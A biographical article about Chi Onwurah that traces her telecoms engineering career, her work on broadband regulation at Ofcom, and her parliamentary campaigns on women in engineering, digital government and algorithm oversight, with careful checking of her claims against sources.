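# Chi Onwurah: from electrical engineer to chair of the Commons science committee

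## Studying electrical engineering and building telephone networks, 1984 to 2004

Dame Chi Onwurah (born 1965) is a British electrical engineer and Labour politician. She worked in telecommunications for 23 years, finishing at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. In 2010 she became MP for Newcastle upon Tyne Central. For most of the next fourteen years she was a shadow minister, an MP who speaks for an opposition party on a minister's subject. Since September 2024 she has chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, a cross-party select committee that takes evidence, questions ministers and publishes recommendations the government need not accept.

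### Newcastle and Imperial College

Onwurah grew up on a council estate in Newcastle. Her mother used to take the children to the city's science museum, where Onwurah saw the *Turbinia*, Charles Parsons' steam turbine ship. She told the poet Benjamin Zephaniah, in The Open University's *The Z files*, that it was the fastest ship in the world in its day, and that she admired it because it was both useful and beautiful. The family had no money. She always knew she would have to earn her living, and she wanted work that inspired her.

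Onwurah considered pure science, but at about 14, when she had to pick her exam subjects, she decided that she wanted to make the world work better and not only to understand it, as she told UKESF (2023), a body that promotes careers in electronics. She chose electrical engineering because *Star Trek* gave her the idea of building spaceships and that field seemed to offer her the best chance of doing so, according to Else's *Reaching for the stars*, a 2013 profile for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers.

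Onwurah entered Imperial College London in 1984 and specialised in telecommunications, then a small but growing field. Around 12% of the students were women, though it is not quite clear which students this figure covers. Else gives it when describing Onwurah's time at Imperial, while Onwurah, in *From Nigeria to Westminster, Chi Onwurah reflects on the lessons*, applies it to engineering students in general and says the proportion was 14% almost forty years later. This slow change motivated her later campaigning as an MP.

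Her memories of the place are mostly bad. She described the atmosphere to Else as "very misogynist and racist at times". The Royal School of Mines, a part of Imperial, put on a sex show every year, she said, and the rag mag, a joke magazine that students sold for charity, was full of racist and sexist material. Most of her professors seemed to think that none of this was their business, and some joined in. (She also admits to falling asleep in lectures and nearly blowing up the power laboratory.)

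Imperial's student newspaper, Felix, supports Onwurah's account of the sexism. In October 1985 it reported that the College Secretary, John Smith, had spoken out against the School of Mines' "Hon Porn's Night". Smith said that the administration firmly opposed the event but preferred to leave the matter to the students' union, and he worried about how few women chose to come to the college. The same report said that students had dropped the previous year's night after protests, so it was not held every year. In May 1986 a Felix editorial complained that the rag mag had brought Imperial much bad publicity, and a later issue described the magazine as "slated in the press". Neither passage describes what the magazine printed, so Onwurah remains the main witness to the racism.

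She could have stayed for a four-year master's but left in 1987 with a three-year Bachelor of Engineering degree. According to Else, she left because of the atmosphere.

### Northern Telecom and the 32-call board

Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment later known as Nortel, had sponsored her final year and then hired her as a hardware engineer. She stayed for eight years, first in the UK and then in Paris, and rose to senior engineer and project manager. The industry was moving from analogue to digital telephony, and her best-known hardware was part of that change.

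An analogue telephone line carries speech as a continuously varying voltage. To turn it into digits, the equipment first filters out everything above about 4 kHz, which leaves the voice easy to understand. It then measures the voltage 8,000 times a second, twice that upper limit, because fewer measurements would not be enough to rebuild the wave at the other end. It rounds each measurement to one of 256 levels, and a number with 256 possible values takes up 8 bits. One direction of one call therefore needs

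8,000 measurements per second × 8 bits = 64,000 bits per second, or 64 kbit/s.

Equipment along the way can regenerate the bits of digital speech exactly, so the signal does not fade into noise with distance as an analogue one does. Many calls can also share one cable by taking turns to send 8 bits each.

The Integrated Services Digital Network, or ISDN, was a set of standards that extended these 64 kbit/s channels from the telephone company's exchanges to the customer's own premises. A small office might take two channels. A large one took a "primary rate" connection, which in Europe had 32:

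32 × 64 kbit/s = 2,048 kbit/s.

At the customer's end, the connection ran into a private automatic branch exchange (PABX), a company's own telephone switch. Staff can call each other's extensions directly and dial 9 for an outside line, as they already could on *PABX No. 1*, an early British model.

Onwurah designed a board to sit at this junction. It was slightly smaller than a sheet of A4, and she told UKESF that it could connect 32 voice calls at once and control where they went and how good they sounded. If the board followed the European standard, she was probably counting channels, only 30 of which carry calls. Of the other two, one keeps the two ends in step and one carries the instructions for setting up calls.

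For comparison, *POEEJ Vol 73 Part 1 April 1980* (1980), an issue of the Post Office engineers' journal, described a small digital office exchange called the Monarch 120. It needed a separate analogue-to-digital interface for every line. Each board had two or four interfaces, and a shelf of boards held at most 32. The comparison makes her design look slightly better than it was, because calls on a primary rate connection arrive in digital form and the board doesn't have to convert them. Newer boards soon outperformed hers. She told Zephaniah that a board of the same size could by then carry about 1,500 conversations, some 47 times as many, or 96,000 kbit/s at the old rate per call.

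She also says the board was a world first. She told UKESF it was the first double-sided surface-mount Primary Rate Interface for ISDN. In *International Women in Engineering Day 2025*, a post on a government blog, Onwurah (2025) called it the first double-sided surface-mount PABX board. Both descriptions can fit the same board, but the second is broader, because a primary rate interface is only one of many kinds of board in a PABX.

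Surface mounting means soldering components to pads on the face of a circuit board. In the older method, manufacturers pushed the components' wire legs through drilled holes and soldered them on the other side, so components on one face used up space on both. Without the holes, a designer can fill both faces, but the board is harder to make because the finished side has to withstand the soldering of the second.

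Surface mounting was already in use in telephone switching before she graduated. Flodman (1985), in *An Unsymmetric Metal Base PWB*, described a new central processor for Ericsson's AXE exchange that used it to save a great deal of space. The AXE was a large public exchange, so Flodman's processor does not contradict her. Still, her own word appears to be the only support for either version of the claim, with no patent, trade report or statement from Nortel to back it up. The narrower version is quite believable, given how new ISDN was. Confirming the wider one would require knowing what every other maker of office exchanges was developing at the time.

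### Cable and Wireless, Global TeleSystems and Teligent

In 1995 Onwurah returned to the UK to work in product development at Cable and Wireless, a British company with an international network. Over four years she led the planning and development of a £300 million global virtual private network service. Such a service gives a company with offices in many countries what looks like its own network, with its own numbering and call routing, but the traffic travels over lines shared with the carrier's other customers, so the company does not have to rent a dedicated line between every pair of offices.

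She then spent a year in product strategy at Global TeleSystems, another international carrier. In 2000 she moved to the United States to join Teligent, which sold wireless local loop. This technology replaces the cable between a customer's building and the telephone network with a radio link, so a new company can reach customers without digging up streets or paying the incumbent to use its wires.

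Else writes that she built wireless networks there. Newcastle University's *Ms Chi Onwurah*, an official biography, lists her as Director of Market Development at Teligent and Director of Product Strategy at Global TeleSystems. By her mid-thirties, then, she was deciding what networks should offer and to whom, some years after she had stopped designing circuits. That move fits with the executive MBA she took at Manchester Business School while working. She is also a Chartered Engineer, a UK professional title that requires a peer review of an engineer's competence, and her professional body is the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

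She was still usually the exception in the room. People asked her whether English was her first language, whether she was really a qualified engineer and whether she was after a rich husband. In Hydrock's *Black History Month keynote* (2022), a talk at an engineering consultancy, she recalled passing the time in meetings by working out the square root of the number of women present, which was always one because she was the only woman there.

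### The GSM network in Nigeria

Her last job before Ofcom took her to Nigeria to work on a network using GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that spread worldwide in the 1990s and 2000s. Mobile service was especially useful there because fixed lines were scarce. IFC, the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, was considering backing the operator MTN Nigeria when its *Summary of Proposed Investment* (2002) counted about 400,000 fixed lines for over 125 million people, or roughly one for every 310. MTN, a South African company, had won its licence at auction in early 2001. *Four operators place hopes in Nigerian potential* (Gregson, 2001) put the fee at US$285 million.

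GSM builds on the idea of dividing a country into cells, which the University of Salford's *Analogue Mobiles* traces to a 1947 proposal by D. H. Ring and W. R. Young of Bell Laboratories. Radio spectrum is scarce, and a single powerful transmitter uses up a frequency across a whole city for one call. Each cell instead has a low-power transmitter, so cells far enough apart can use the same frequencies at the same time. GSM made the radio link digital and let up to eight calls take turns on each radio channel. The phone compresses speech to about 13 kbit/s to save spectrum, and the network expands it to the standard 64 kbit/s before passing it to the fixed telephone system.

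Most of the work in rolling out a mobile network is civil engineering. For every cell, the operator has to find a site, put up a mast, install a base station and connect it, by cable or microwave radio, to a switching centre that routes calls and tracks where each phone is. All of this equipment has to run day and night, but Nigeria had no reliable electricity supply at the time, according to BBC Radio 4's *Chi Onwurah on why engineering is a caring profession*. Without one, each site needs its own diesel generator, batteries to cover the gap while the generator starts, and a fuel tank that has to be guarded and refilled by lorry. If one tank runs dry, more than one cell can lose service, because masts often relay each other's traffic.

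Nitel, the existing state telephone operator, was a bottleneck too. *MTN to launch Nigerian GSM network on Aug 8* (Doran, 2001) reported that MTN would open in Lagos, Abuja and Port Harcourt with capacity for 100,000 lines, but Nitel could give it only 5,000 voice channels into the fixed network. With every line in use, no more than one MTN customer in twenty could have been talking through Nitel's system at once.

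Demand was nevertheless enormous. According to IFC, MTN had about 250,000 subscribers by the end of February 2002 and was adding about 2,000 a day. The country's mobile operators together already had more than half a million subscribers, which exceeded the total number of fixed lines.

This was not literally Nigeria's first mobile phone network, although Onwurah has often described it that way and Else and BBC Radio 4 repeat the claim in some form. Techpoint Africa, a technology news site, dates the country's first mobile network to 1992 and credits it to MTS. The University of Pennsylvania's *Telecommunications in Nigeria* likewise lists cellular telephones among Nitel's services from the start of the 1990s. Coverage was thin and very few Nigerians used these systems, which may be why people forget them.

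"First GSM network" is much closer to accurate, but MTN had a rival, Econet, which later became Airtel Nigeria. Both were racing to meet the regulator's deadline of 9 August 2001. GSMA's company profile, *Airtel Networks Limited*, dates Econet's commercial launch to 5 August. Techpoint Africa reports that Econet was operating by 7 August and MTN a day later, the date MTN's executives had given Doran. Nairametrics (2019) gives 8 August for Econet and only the month for MTN. The exact day is uncertain, but the available dates suggest that Econet launched on the same day as MTN or slightly earlier.

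The two companies also dispute the first call. Pulse Nigeria (2025) records one by Econet on 6 May 2001. Techeconomy credits MTN with the first call, on 16 May, which could be right only if Econet's did not count as a commercial call. The evidence shows only that MTN's was one of the first two GSM networks in Nigeria. Onwurah told UKESF in 2023 that she was "helping build out" the first GSM network, which is more careful about her share of the work.

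Her exact position there is unclear. Else writes that she worked for MTN. Newcastle University does not mention MTN and describes her as a partner in Hammatan Ventures, a US consultancy that was developing the GSM markets in Nigeria and South Africa. The simplest explanation is that MTN, a South African company with a new Nigerian network, was Hammatan's client, but no published source appears to confirm this. She stayed two years according to Else's profile and three according to the Hydrock talk, and neither gives the month she arrived. She may have worked on the launch, the expansion that followed, or both.

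Her time in Nigeria changed her view of what engineering could do by itself. Seeing the damage from decades of oil extraction made her ask how far engineers are responsible for the technologies they create. She also told Hydrock that designing the best network in the world was not enough, because it depended on politics whether the network was built and whether people could afford it or had the skills to use it. That was one of her reasons for later standing for Parliament. Her first step in that direction was to come home in 2004 and join the regulator Ofcom.

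## Head of telecoms technology at Ofcom, 2004 to 2010

Onwurah joined Ofcom just after it took over telecoms regulation from Oftel. In *Speech to Nominet* (2010), a talk to the company that runs the .uk internet domain, she recalled that she had come to help write Ofcom's Strategic Review of Telecommunications. She became head of telecoms technology, a job that Else describes as analysing where networks and fibre were heading so that Ofcom could write better rules for them.

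A profile by CSaP, the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, adds that she led Ofcom's technology strategy abroad, particularly on technical standards and European Commission policy. She already knew that standards work could be slow. She told the software company Opencast (2023) that she had spent about two years at Northern Telecom on signalling standards that let different equipment communicate. The Ofcom post let her influence decisions but not make them, so she was only partly responsible for Ofcom's record in these years.

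### Sharing the copper line

BT, the former state monopoly, owned the telephone line to most homes. Cable companies had built a second network past fewer than half of them. Any other company that wanted to sell broadband had to rent something from BT, a competitor. In the simplest arrangement, the company resold a service that BT had designed, so it could compete on little besides price.

Local loop unbundling gave rivals more control. Each home had its own pair of copper wires running to the local telephone exchange. When a customer switched, an engineer there moved the pair from BT's broadband equipment to the rival's in the same building. The rival paid BT rent for the wires but chose the equipment, speed and price. Some rivals installed better equipment than BT's and sold faster connections.

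The rule was older than Ofcom, but it had its main effect while Onwurah worked there. Ofcom's *Regulatory challenges posed by next generation access networks* (2006) reported more than a million unbundled lines by November 2006, up from 210,000 at the end of 2005. The price of a typical 1 Mbit/s connection fell from £30 a month in 2004 to £15 in 2005, but most of the unbundling came later, so it cannot fully explain the cut. Unbundling also did not reach everyone. A rival needs enough customers at an exchange to cover the cost of its equipment there, and in 2009 about 20% of the population still lived in areas where no company had found this worthwhile.

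Unbundling left BT with a reason to favour its own retail business over its rivals, for example by connecting its own customers first. The Strategic Review dealt with this through operational separation. In September 2005 Ofcom accepted undertakings from BT to run its access network as a separate division, now called Openreach. Openreach had to offer its main products to rivals and the rest of BT at the same price and through the same ordering systems. BT still owned Openreach, whereas structural separation would have given the network a different owner.

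The Register's *Ofcom must tackle 'monopolistic' provider BT, says shadow digital minister Chi Onwurah* (2016) also credits her with helping to write the review. The review is the Ofcom work from this period most clearly linked to her, although neither account describes what she contributed.

### Why fibre was harder to share

Broadband signals fade quickly along copper, so faster services need fibre closer to the home. Next generation access means replacing some or all of the copper between the exchange and the home with fibre or another faster link. (Next generation *networks*, which Newcastle University's *Chi Onwurah* gives as the focus of her Ofcom job, strictly means something else: carrying calls and data together over one internet-based core network. BT had planned to replace its whole telephone network that way but had dropped the idea by mid-2009.)

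BT's main plan was to run fibre to the street cabinet and use the existing copper for the last stretch. A rival with equipment in the exchange could not use the new fibre. To match BT's speeds, it would have to move its equipment out to the cabinets and take over the copper there, which is called sub-loop unbundling. BT had offered this since 2001, but almost nobody had bought it. A cabinet serves far fewer homes than an exchange, and the rival's share of those customers would have to pay for its own cabinet on the pavement, a power supply and a fibre link back to its network.

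How easily rivals can share fibre that runs all the way to the home depends on the network's design. If every home has its own fibre to the exchange, an engineer can move that fibre to a rival's equipment, much as with copper. A passive optical network is cheaper to build, but its homes share a fibre from the exchange. An unpowered splitter nearer the customers divides the light among, say, 32 homes. All 32 receive the same light, and the box in each home picks out its own data. The homes take turns to transmit, on a schedule set by equipment at the exchange, because simultaneous signals would collide on the shared fibre. If BT handed that fibre to a rival, the rival would get all 32 homes, including those of customers who wanted to stay with BT. The rival could instead connect at the splitter, but it would first have to bring its own fibre almost to the customers' doors.

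One alternative was to give each company or customer its own wavelength of light, since different wavelengths can travel along one fibre without interfering. In 2006 Ofcom considered the equipment largely untested in access networks and possibly too complex and expensive.

A second was active access, in which BT runs both the fibre and the electronics and gives the rival a stream of data for each customer. Rivals had bought such products over copper, but BT had built in so many features that there was little left for them to design. Ofcom therefore worked with the industry on a plainer version using Ethernet, the standard used in office networks. It set five requirements, including secure separation of traffic and the freedom for rivals to supply their own equipment in the home. Ofcom's *Delivering super-fast broadband in the UK* (2009) found that BT's planned product did well on one, the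 choice of where rivals could connect. The product partly met three and missed the last, multicast, which sends a television channel through the network once for many viewers. Ofcom was also helping to turn the requirements into international standards. That work fell within Onwurah's remit as CSaP describes it, so she probably contributed to it.

The third was to share only the ducts and poles. A rival would run its own fibre through BT's underground pipes and along BT's poles. The rival would have the most to build under this option, but it could build what it liked, such as fibre to the home where BT had stopped at the cabinet. It would also avoid much of the digging, and Ofcom estimated that civil works can make up around 70% of the cost of a new network.

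### What Ofcom decided in 2009

Ofcom first had to decide whether BT should have to share its new fibre with rivals. The United States had exempted new fibre from sharing, and Germany was debating a temporary exemption. Ofcom rejected both approaches for the UK in 2006 because too few homes had access to a second network. It preferred rivals to compete at the point in the network closest to the customer that they could sustain.

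In practice, Ofcom's March 2009 statement relied mostly on active access, the shallower kind. No company had expressed interest in using unbundled fibre or cabinets in the near term, and BT argued that having to offer them would undermine its case for investing. Ofcom kept the existing right to sub-loop unbundling and asked BT to design its cabinets so that rivals could join later, provided this added no significant cost or delay. It let BT set the price of active products for the time being, reasoning that ordinary broadband and competing networks would hold it down.

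This set a direction, but in July Ofcom's *Next Generation Networks* (2009) still described it as unclear which wholesale products should support competition over fibre, and left the question to its coming market reviews.

### Her case for competition

Onwurah gave her own view after leaving Ofcom, when she was a shadow minister, in *Interview with Chi Onwurah MP*, which the regulatory consultancy Aphaia published around January 2013. The interviewer put to her an argument he often heard from incumbents, that governments must choose between competition and investment.

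An example with invented figures shows why the argument is serious. Suppose a network costs £100 million and is equally likely to bring in £150 million or £70 million. The average is £110 million, so it is worth building. Then suppose a regulator makes the owner share the network at prices that limit the good result to £110 million. Nobody compensates the owner for the bad result, so the average falls to £90 million and the company does not build. Ofcom had accepted this reasoning in 2006, and its remedy was to let prices reflect the risk at the time of the investment. It added that if a company would invest only because it could use the network to overcharge or shut out rivals, the public loses no efficient investment when the company decides not to.

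Onwurah said the choice was "in the main" artificial. Research she had seen at Ofcom showed that competitive markets attracted more investment than single-provider markets. She conceded that the prospect of competition might put an individual company off investing, but thought the long-run gains from competition would outweigh that company's loss.

She did not name the research, and Ofcom's 2006 paper only partly supports her. American companies were building fibre quickly after their exemption, which supports the incumbents' case, but they also faced the kind of strong competition she favoured, from cable. Britain had lively competition in services over copper lines but very little new fibre. Ofcom attributed the lack of fibre partly to weak competition between complete networks, but also to copper lines that could still go faster and a pay-television market that was already mature.

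She also told Aphaia that pure service competition, in which companies resell much the same product, had failed because it gave customers too little real choice. She said companies needed enough control of the infrastructure to offer something different, though not necessarily parallel networks, and suggested Ethernet access, active line access or perhaps separate wavelengths. When she said unbundling does not work for fibre, the interviewer objected that this was true of passive optical networks but not of networks with a separate fibre to each home. She accepted that his point was generally valid, though she saw practical difficulties with those networks too, and replied that BT was not planning to build one.

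Onwurah said BT's operational separation had worked fairly well for copper, but fibre did not offer the same technical point at which to divide the network. If BT ended up with a fibre monopoly, she said, Ofcom would have to examine structural separation among other remedies. She was "certainly not calling for" it, because it would have many disadvantages and needed more analysis than a shadow minister could do.

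Three years later she was more willing to criticise the review she had worked on. She told The Register that Ofcom had not regulated next generation broadband, partly on the principle that regulators leave emerging markets alone. In hindsight, she said, it should have looked harder at how investment in fibre to the home would come about. BT replied that fibre to the home would have cost five times as much as fibre to the cabinet, taken five times as long and been "completely unnecessary". BT's points about cost and time are harder to dismiss than its claim that fibre to the home was unnecessary, which now looks wrong because Openreach has since built it to millions of homes.

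She mostly blamed the Conservative-led governments after 2010, which gave BT public money to extend its network. In Parallel Parliament's *Telecommunications Infrastructure (Leasehold Property) Bill* (2020), a record of a Commons debate, she called the result the "re-monopolisation" of broadband. The subsidies may well have strengthened BT's position, but Ofcom had already accepted in 2009, while she worked there, that most competitors using BT's fibre would also depend on BT's electronics.

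### Did she oversee the development of PIA?

At Ofcom, Onwurah "oversaw the development of" Physical Infrastructure Access (PIA), according to *Chi Onwurah*, a speaker biography from the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a health research centre. PIA gives BT's rivals a regulated right to run their own fibre through its ducts and along its poles.

The idea of duct sharing predated Onwurah's time at Ofcom. Oftel had considered it several times, and in 2002 declined to require it because few operators wanted it and the practical problems were large. Ofcom raised the question again in 2006. Onwurah's clearest link to the idea is *Next Generation New Build* (2008), a consultation on fibre for new housing that included duct access among its five topics. She told the Commons in 2020 that she ran it. When Ofcom launched the consultation in April 2008, it also announced a survey of existing infrastructure,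 as Converge Digest reported, and pointed to "remarkable results" from similar surveys in France.

She also spoke publicly for Ofcom about the next step, a wider consultation on super-fast broadband in September 2008. MarkJ (2008), in *Ofcom Launches Next Generation Broadband (NGA) Action Plan*, called her video interview for it "spin". Two operators responded to the consultation with interest in duct access, the first British operators to express it publicly.

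The consultants Analysys Mason carried out the survey for Ofcom and finished it in December 2008. They opened 817 of BT's underground chambers in 11 towns and cities and looked into about 18,000 duct ends. Of these, 78% had room for at least one more 25 mm tube, which could carry a rival's fibre, and 22% were full. This was encouraging, but a cable needs space along its entire route. If a route had ten sections with a single duct in each, and every duct had the same 78% chance of having room, the chance of getting all the way through would be

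0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

Most sections have several ducts, which considerably improves the odds of finding spare room, but a blockage deep inside a duct could not be seen from its end. Some chambers were full of water or sewage, and BT's drawings were often out of date. The sample covered only about 0.02% of BT's ducts and left out the stretch between the cabinet and the home, where Ofcom expected the least spare room.

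Ofcom concluded in March 2009 that duct access was "worthy of further investigation" but was not an immediate solution by itself. It proposed an obligation on BT in March 2010 and imposed it that October, five months after Onwurah entered Parliament. The early investigation happened while she was head of telecoms technology, but the final decision and the working product came after she left. No published source appears to name her as the leader of the duct survey or of the proposal that followed. She also did not mention ducts when she listed alternatives to unbundling for Aphaia, although she was only giving examples. Saying that she "helped to start the work that led to PIA" would be safer than saying that she "oversaw" it.

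PIA took years to have much effect. As late as March 2016, Onwurah told MPs that opening up ducts and poles was one of the two main aims of Ofcom's latest review (Parallel Parliament, *BT Service Standards Debate*, 2016). The early rules also limited what rivals could use the ducts for. Even under the later "mixed usage" rules described by ISPreview, a rival could sell other services only from a local network that also offered broadband. Ofcom's *PIMR consultation* set out a July 2018 plan to remove such limits. BT Group objected that removing them in already competitive business markets could damage competition and investment, but Ofcom went ahead in 2019.

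Fibre coverage then rose quickly, from 10% of homes in January 2020, according to the figure Onwurah gave the Commons, to about three-quarters in 2025, according to Ofcom. PIA directly accounts for only part of that increase, because Openreach built much of the fibre itself. Its clearest effect is on Openreach's rivals. ISPreview's *Openreach Calls for Virgin Media to Open UK Cable Ducts to Rivals* (2024) noted a "dramatic increase" in their building since 2021. Their competition probably also led Openreach to build faster, but the coverage figures cannot show by how much.

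## Newcastle MP and opposition spokesperson, 2010 to 2024

Onwurah joined the Labour Party at 16, but her chance to enter Parliament came in 2009, when Jim Cousins, the Labour MP for Newcastle upon Tyne Central, announced that he would stand down. She told Else that if she was ever going to represent her home city, this was the time. She thought she was so unlikely to succeed that applying did not feel like deciding to leave engineering.

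Labour chose Onwurah from a shortlist of 14 women. The selection panel liked her engineering background and local roots, but some members worried about her race. She recalled in The Guardian's *Labour's Chi Onwurah denies she made racism claim against Corbyn* that one member told her the far-right British National Party (BNP) might exploit a black candidacy and cost Labour the seat. She said in Chakelian's *Instead of getting Jackanory, I got the Trades Union Congress* (2014), a *New Statesman* interview, that very few people took this view.

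Onwurah won the seat on 6 May 2010 with 45.9% of the vote and a majority of 7,466 over the Liberal Democrats, and became Newcastle's first black MP. The BNP won 6.7%. Cousins had won by only 3,982 votes in 2005, but on different boundaries. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Newcastle Upon Tyne Central* adjusts for the change and shows Labour's share falling by 4.6 points, compared with about six points nationally, so there is little sign that choosing a black candidate hurt the party.

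According to UK Parliament's *Chi Onwurah Elections won*, she held the seat by 12,673 votes in 2015, 14,937 in 2017 and 12,278 in 2019, then won its successor, Newcastle upon Tyne Central and West, by 11,060 in 2024 after a boundary change abolished the old seat.

### The maiden speech

In her first speech, on 8 June 2010, Onwurah argued that Britain had been wrong to leave engineering behind. She said in *2010 Maiden Speech in the House of Commons* that the country was choosing to become a service economy just as she was choosing to become an engineer. She believed in a strong service sector, but thought that relying on it alone had weakened the country. She said that she had spent much of her career abroad, and that whole northern communities had lost their purpose along with mining, shipbuilding and steel.

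She argued that manufacturing needs patience. At two engineering firms in her constituency she had seen 60-tonne machines that cost millions of pounds and had to last for decades. A company is more willing to risk buying such machines if it can count on trained workers, good transport and favourable taxes, so she asked for all three and for a strong regional development agency. The coalition government abolished the regional agencies in 2012.

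As she pointed out, every party said in 2010 that it wanted more manufacturing. Her history is easier to dispute. Manufacturing's share of the economy shrank in most rich countries over those decades, so British policy can explain only part of the decline. (She also credited George Stephenson with inventing the steam engine, which was about a century old when he built his first locomotive.)

### Her posts in opposition

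Ed Miliband, the new Labour leader, made her a shadow minister that October, and she stayed on the front bench until 2024. The dates below come from TheyWorkForYou, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

| Dates | Labour leader | Subject | Department shadowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 to January 2013 | Ed Miliband | Innovation and science | Business, Innovation and Skills |
| January 2013 to September 2015 | Ed Miliband, then Harriet Harman (acting) | Cyber security, social enterprise and open government | Cabinet Office |
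| September 2015 to October 2016 | Jeremy Corbyn | Culture and the digital economy | Culture, Media and Sport, jointly with Business |
| October 2016 to April 2020 | Jeremy Corbyn | Industrial strategy, science and innovation | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy |
| April 2020 to May 2024 | Keir Starmer | Science, research and innovation, with digital until November 2021 | Business, later Science, Innovation and Technology; also Digital, Culture, Media and Sport until November 2021 |

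Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024) describes her as covering digital policy until 2024, but that part of her job had ended more than two years earlier. She had also started it before Starmer became leader, since she was already speaking as shadow minister for digital in March 2020. Else places her in the shadow cabinet, but her posts were junior ones under one of its members.

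### Women in engineering

Within a month of her first appointment, Onwurah pressed ministers about women in engineering. She told MPs in *Science, Engineering and Technology (Women)* (2010) that women filled only 3% of engineering apprenticeships, a figure she placed "in the realms of statistical error". She asked for an action plan and for continued funding for schemes including Aimhigher, which encouraged young people from poorer backgrounds to go to university. The government closed Aimhigher in 2011.

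In February 2014 she secured a debate on marketing toys separately to girls and boys. She said she had worked among men on three continents, but only toy shops had made her feel she was experiencing segregation. She also argued on economic grounds that if girls learn from toys that building things is for boys, fewer will choose physics, and a country short of engineers will recruit them from only half its population.

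That chain is plausible but hard to test, because the parents, schools and media that influence a child's toys also influence her later choices. The debate changed no law. It was held in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote on the subject. Let Toys Be Toys, a parents' campaign that Onwurah supported, was already persuading shops to drop their "boys" and "girls" signs.

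Onwurah told Else that childcare, professional networks, science teaching and the media's picture of engineering all had to improve together, and that industry would get gender balance "if it really wanted" it. She said in The Courier's *Chi Onwurah discusses her early life, career in politics* (2015) that she had held a scholarship for women in science and engineering, so such schemes already existed in the 1980s. She was more encouraged that business leaders, including men, had begun to see all-male teams as bad for innovation.

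Women's share of places on engineering courses seems to have changed little while she campaigned. In 2014 she said it had fallen to 8%, compared with 12% when she was a student, and more recently she has given a figure of 14%. These figures may not cover the same courses.

### The digital government review

Miliband moved her to the Cabinet Office team in January 2013. She joked to Chakelian that reshuffles moved people "when they're performing at their best", but said the new job was broader and that technology could make government much more efficient.

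Her main project there was a review of digital government, which Labour announced in December 2013 (Chi Onwurah MP, *Labour announces digital government review*, 2013). The following March, she asked an independent advisory board to carry out the review. In *What is Labour's plan for building a digital government?* (2014), she said that digital technology should be used to share power among the many, and accused the coalition of using it to shrink the state.

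Much of the board's report, published that November, concerned local councils. The Government Digital Service, the Cabinet Office unit behind the GOV.UK website, worked mainly for Whitehall. Councils provide many of the services people use most often, and each bought or built most of its own systems. The board wanted the unit to help councils too, and estimated this would save more than £50 million, according to ITPro's *Labour 'to help local government go digital'*. That is a tiny part of what councils spend, so better services were probably a stronger reason for the proposal than savings.

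UKAuthority's *Labour ponders new kind of digital government* considered the report much more than a partisan attack and thought that several of its proposals could become policy whoever won the next election. It also highlighted the board's complaint that a central, technocratic programme was driving the government's reforms. That complaint is in some tension with the plan to give a central unit more to do. Labour had intended to draw on the report for its 2015 manifesto but lost the election, so Onwurah never had the chance to carry out the plan.

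### The dispute with Corbyn

Onwurah had nominated Corbyn for leader to broaden the debate, though she preferred Andy Burnham, and in September 2015 he made her shadow minister for culture and the digital economy. In August 2016, while backing Owen Smith's challenge to Corbyn, she complained in *In any other job, Jeremy Corbyn would have faced an industrial tribunal* (2016) that he had given half her job to Thangam Debbonaire that January without telling either of them. She wrote that he then gave it back without telling Debbonaire and refused for two months to speak to them about it, which wrecked a campaign Onwurah had prepared on library opening hours. Another employer, she wrote, might have faced a claim for constructive dismissal, "probably with racial discrimination thrown in". Corbyn's spokesperson replied, in The Independent's *Jeremy Corbyn accused of 'racial discrimination' by Labour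 MP Chi Onwurah*, that there had been a negotiation over responsibilities, that nobody had been sacked and that it was "clearly not the case" that he had singled her out. Onwurah later said that she had not accused him of racism but had wanted to challenge the idea that he was the only anti-racist in Westminster. Debbonaire had separately criticised his handling of the matter, as LabourList's *Corbyn's management so bad he could have faced employment tribunal, claims frontbencher* (2016) noted, which supports the complaint about management but does not show discrimination.

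### Algorithms and data

In 2016 Onwurah began asking who checks the algorithms, or sets of computational rules, that choose what people see online. On 21 July, in *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, she asked whether the regulatory frameworks for algorithms at Facebook, Google and other platforms were adequate and effective. She also asked that day how easily people could view public-sector algorithms that used their data. Matt Hancock, the minister, began both answers by referring her to a report on distributed ledgers, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, which has little to do with how Facebook ranks news.

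When MPs debated the government's Digital Economy Bill on 13 September, she said that Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders were not employees of the companies they worked for and that "they are all managed by algorithms" (*Digital Economy Bill*, 2016). She also wanted rules on who owns data. A smart energy meter can reveal when a family makes tea and when the children go to sleep. A former energy secretary had told her that the energy companies would own this information, then withdrew the statement.

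Labour did not oppose the Bill, which became law in 2017 without the protections she wanted for these workers. In 2021 the Supreme Court gave Uber drivers some of those protections when it ruled that they were workers with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay, partly because Uber controlled so much of how they worked.

By December 2016 Onwurah was suggesting that a Labour government might regulate algorithms directly. She told the Guardian that employment and competition law already covered the results of algorithms, but asked, "how do we make that regulation effective when we can't see the algorithm?" (quoted in Sophos News, *Lawmaker urges regulating Facebook and Google's algorithms*, 2016). Silicon UK's *Labour Ridiculed For Wanting To Regulate Algorithms* reported that online commentators mocked the idea.

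Her question was better than the mockery suggests, although a regulator does not always need to see the code. She had told MPs that Uber knew people would accept higher fares when their phone batteries were low, and that nobody could verify its assurance that it did not exploit this. But an investigator could test this by requesting the same journey from many pairs of phones, one in each pair with a nearly flat battery, and comparing the fares.

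That test works when the investigator already suspects the battery. It is much less useful when a system weighs thousands of factors and outsiders don't know which to test. A power to inspect the system would help in those cases, but it has limits too, because a machine-learning system may consist of millions of numbers that even its makers struggle to interpret. Publishing the rules would also help people manipulate them, but this is a weaker objection to her proposal, which Silicon UK described as opening algorithms to government.

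She made her fullest argument on 12 January 2017, in *2017 is the year we realise we've been doing the Internet wrong*. She described an app by Reason Digital, a Manchester company, that warned sex workers about dangerous incidents nearby. The app kept each woman's location on her own phone and selected the relevant warnings there. The obvious design would have tracked every user in a central database, and the people the women feared would have tried to break into it.

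Onwurah asked why so few apps worked like this. She blamed habits from the days of slow connections, the narrow social background of early developers, and governments that did not want to intervene. She included her old employer, Ofcom, in that last criticism. She wrote that its staff, herself among them, "strove valiantly, day and night" to keep the internet free of regulation, and that this weakened consumer rights.

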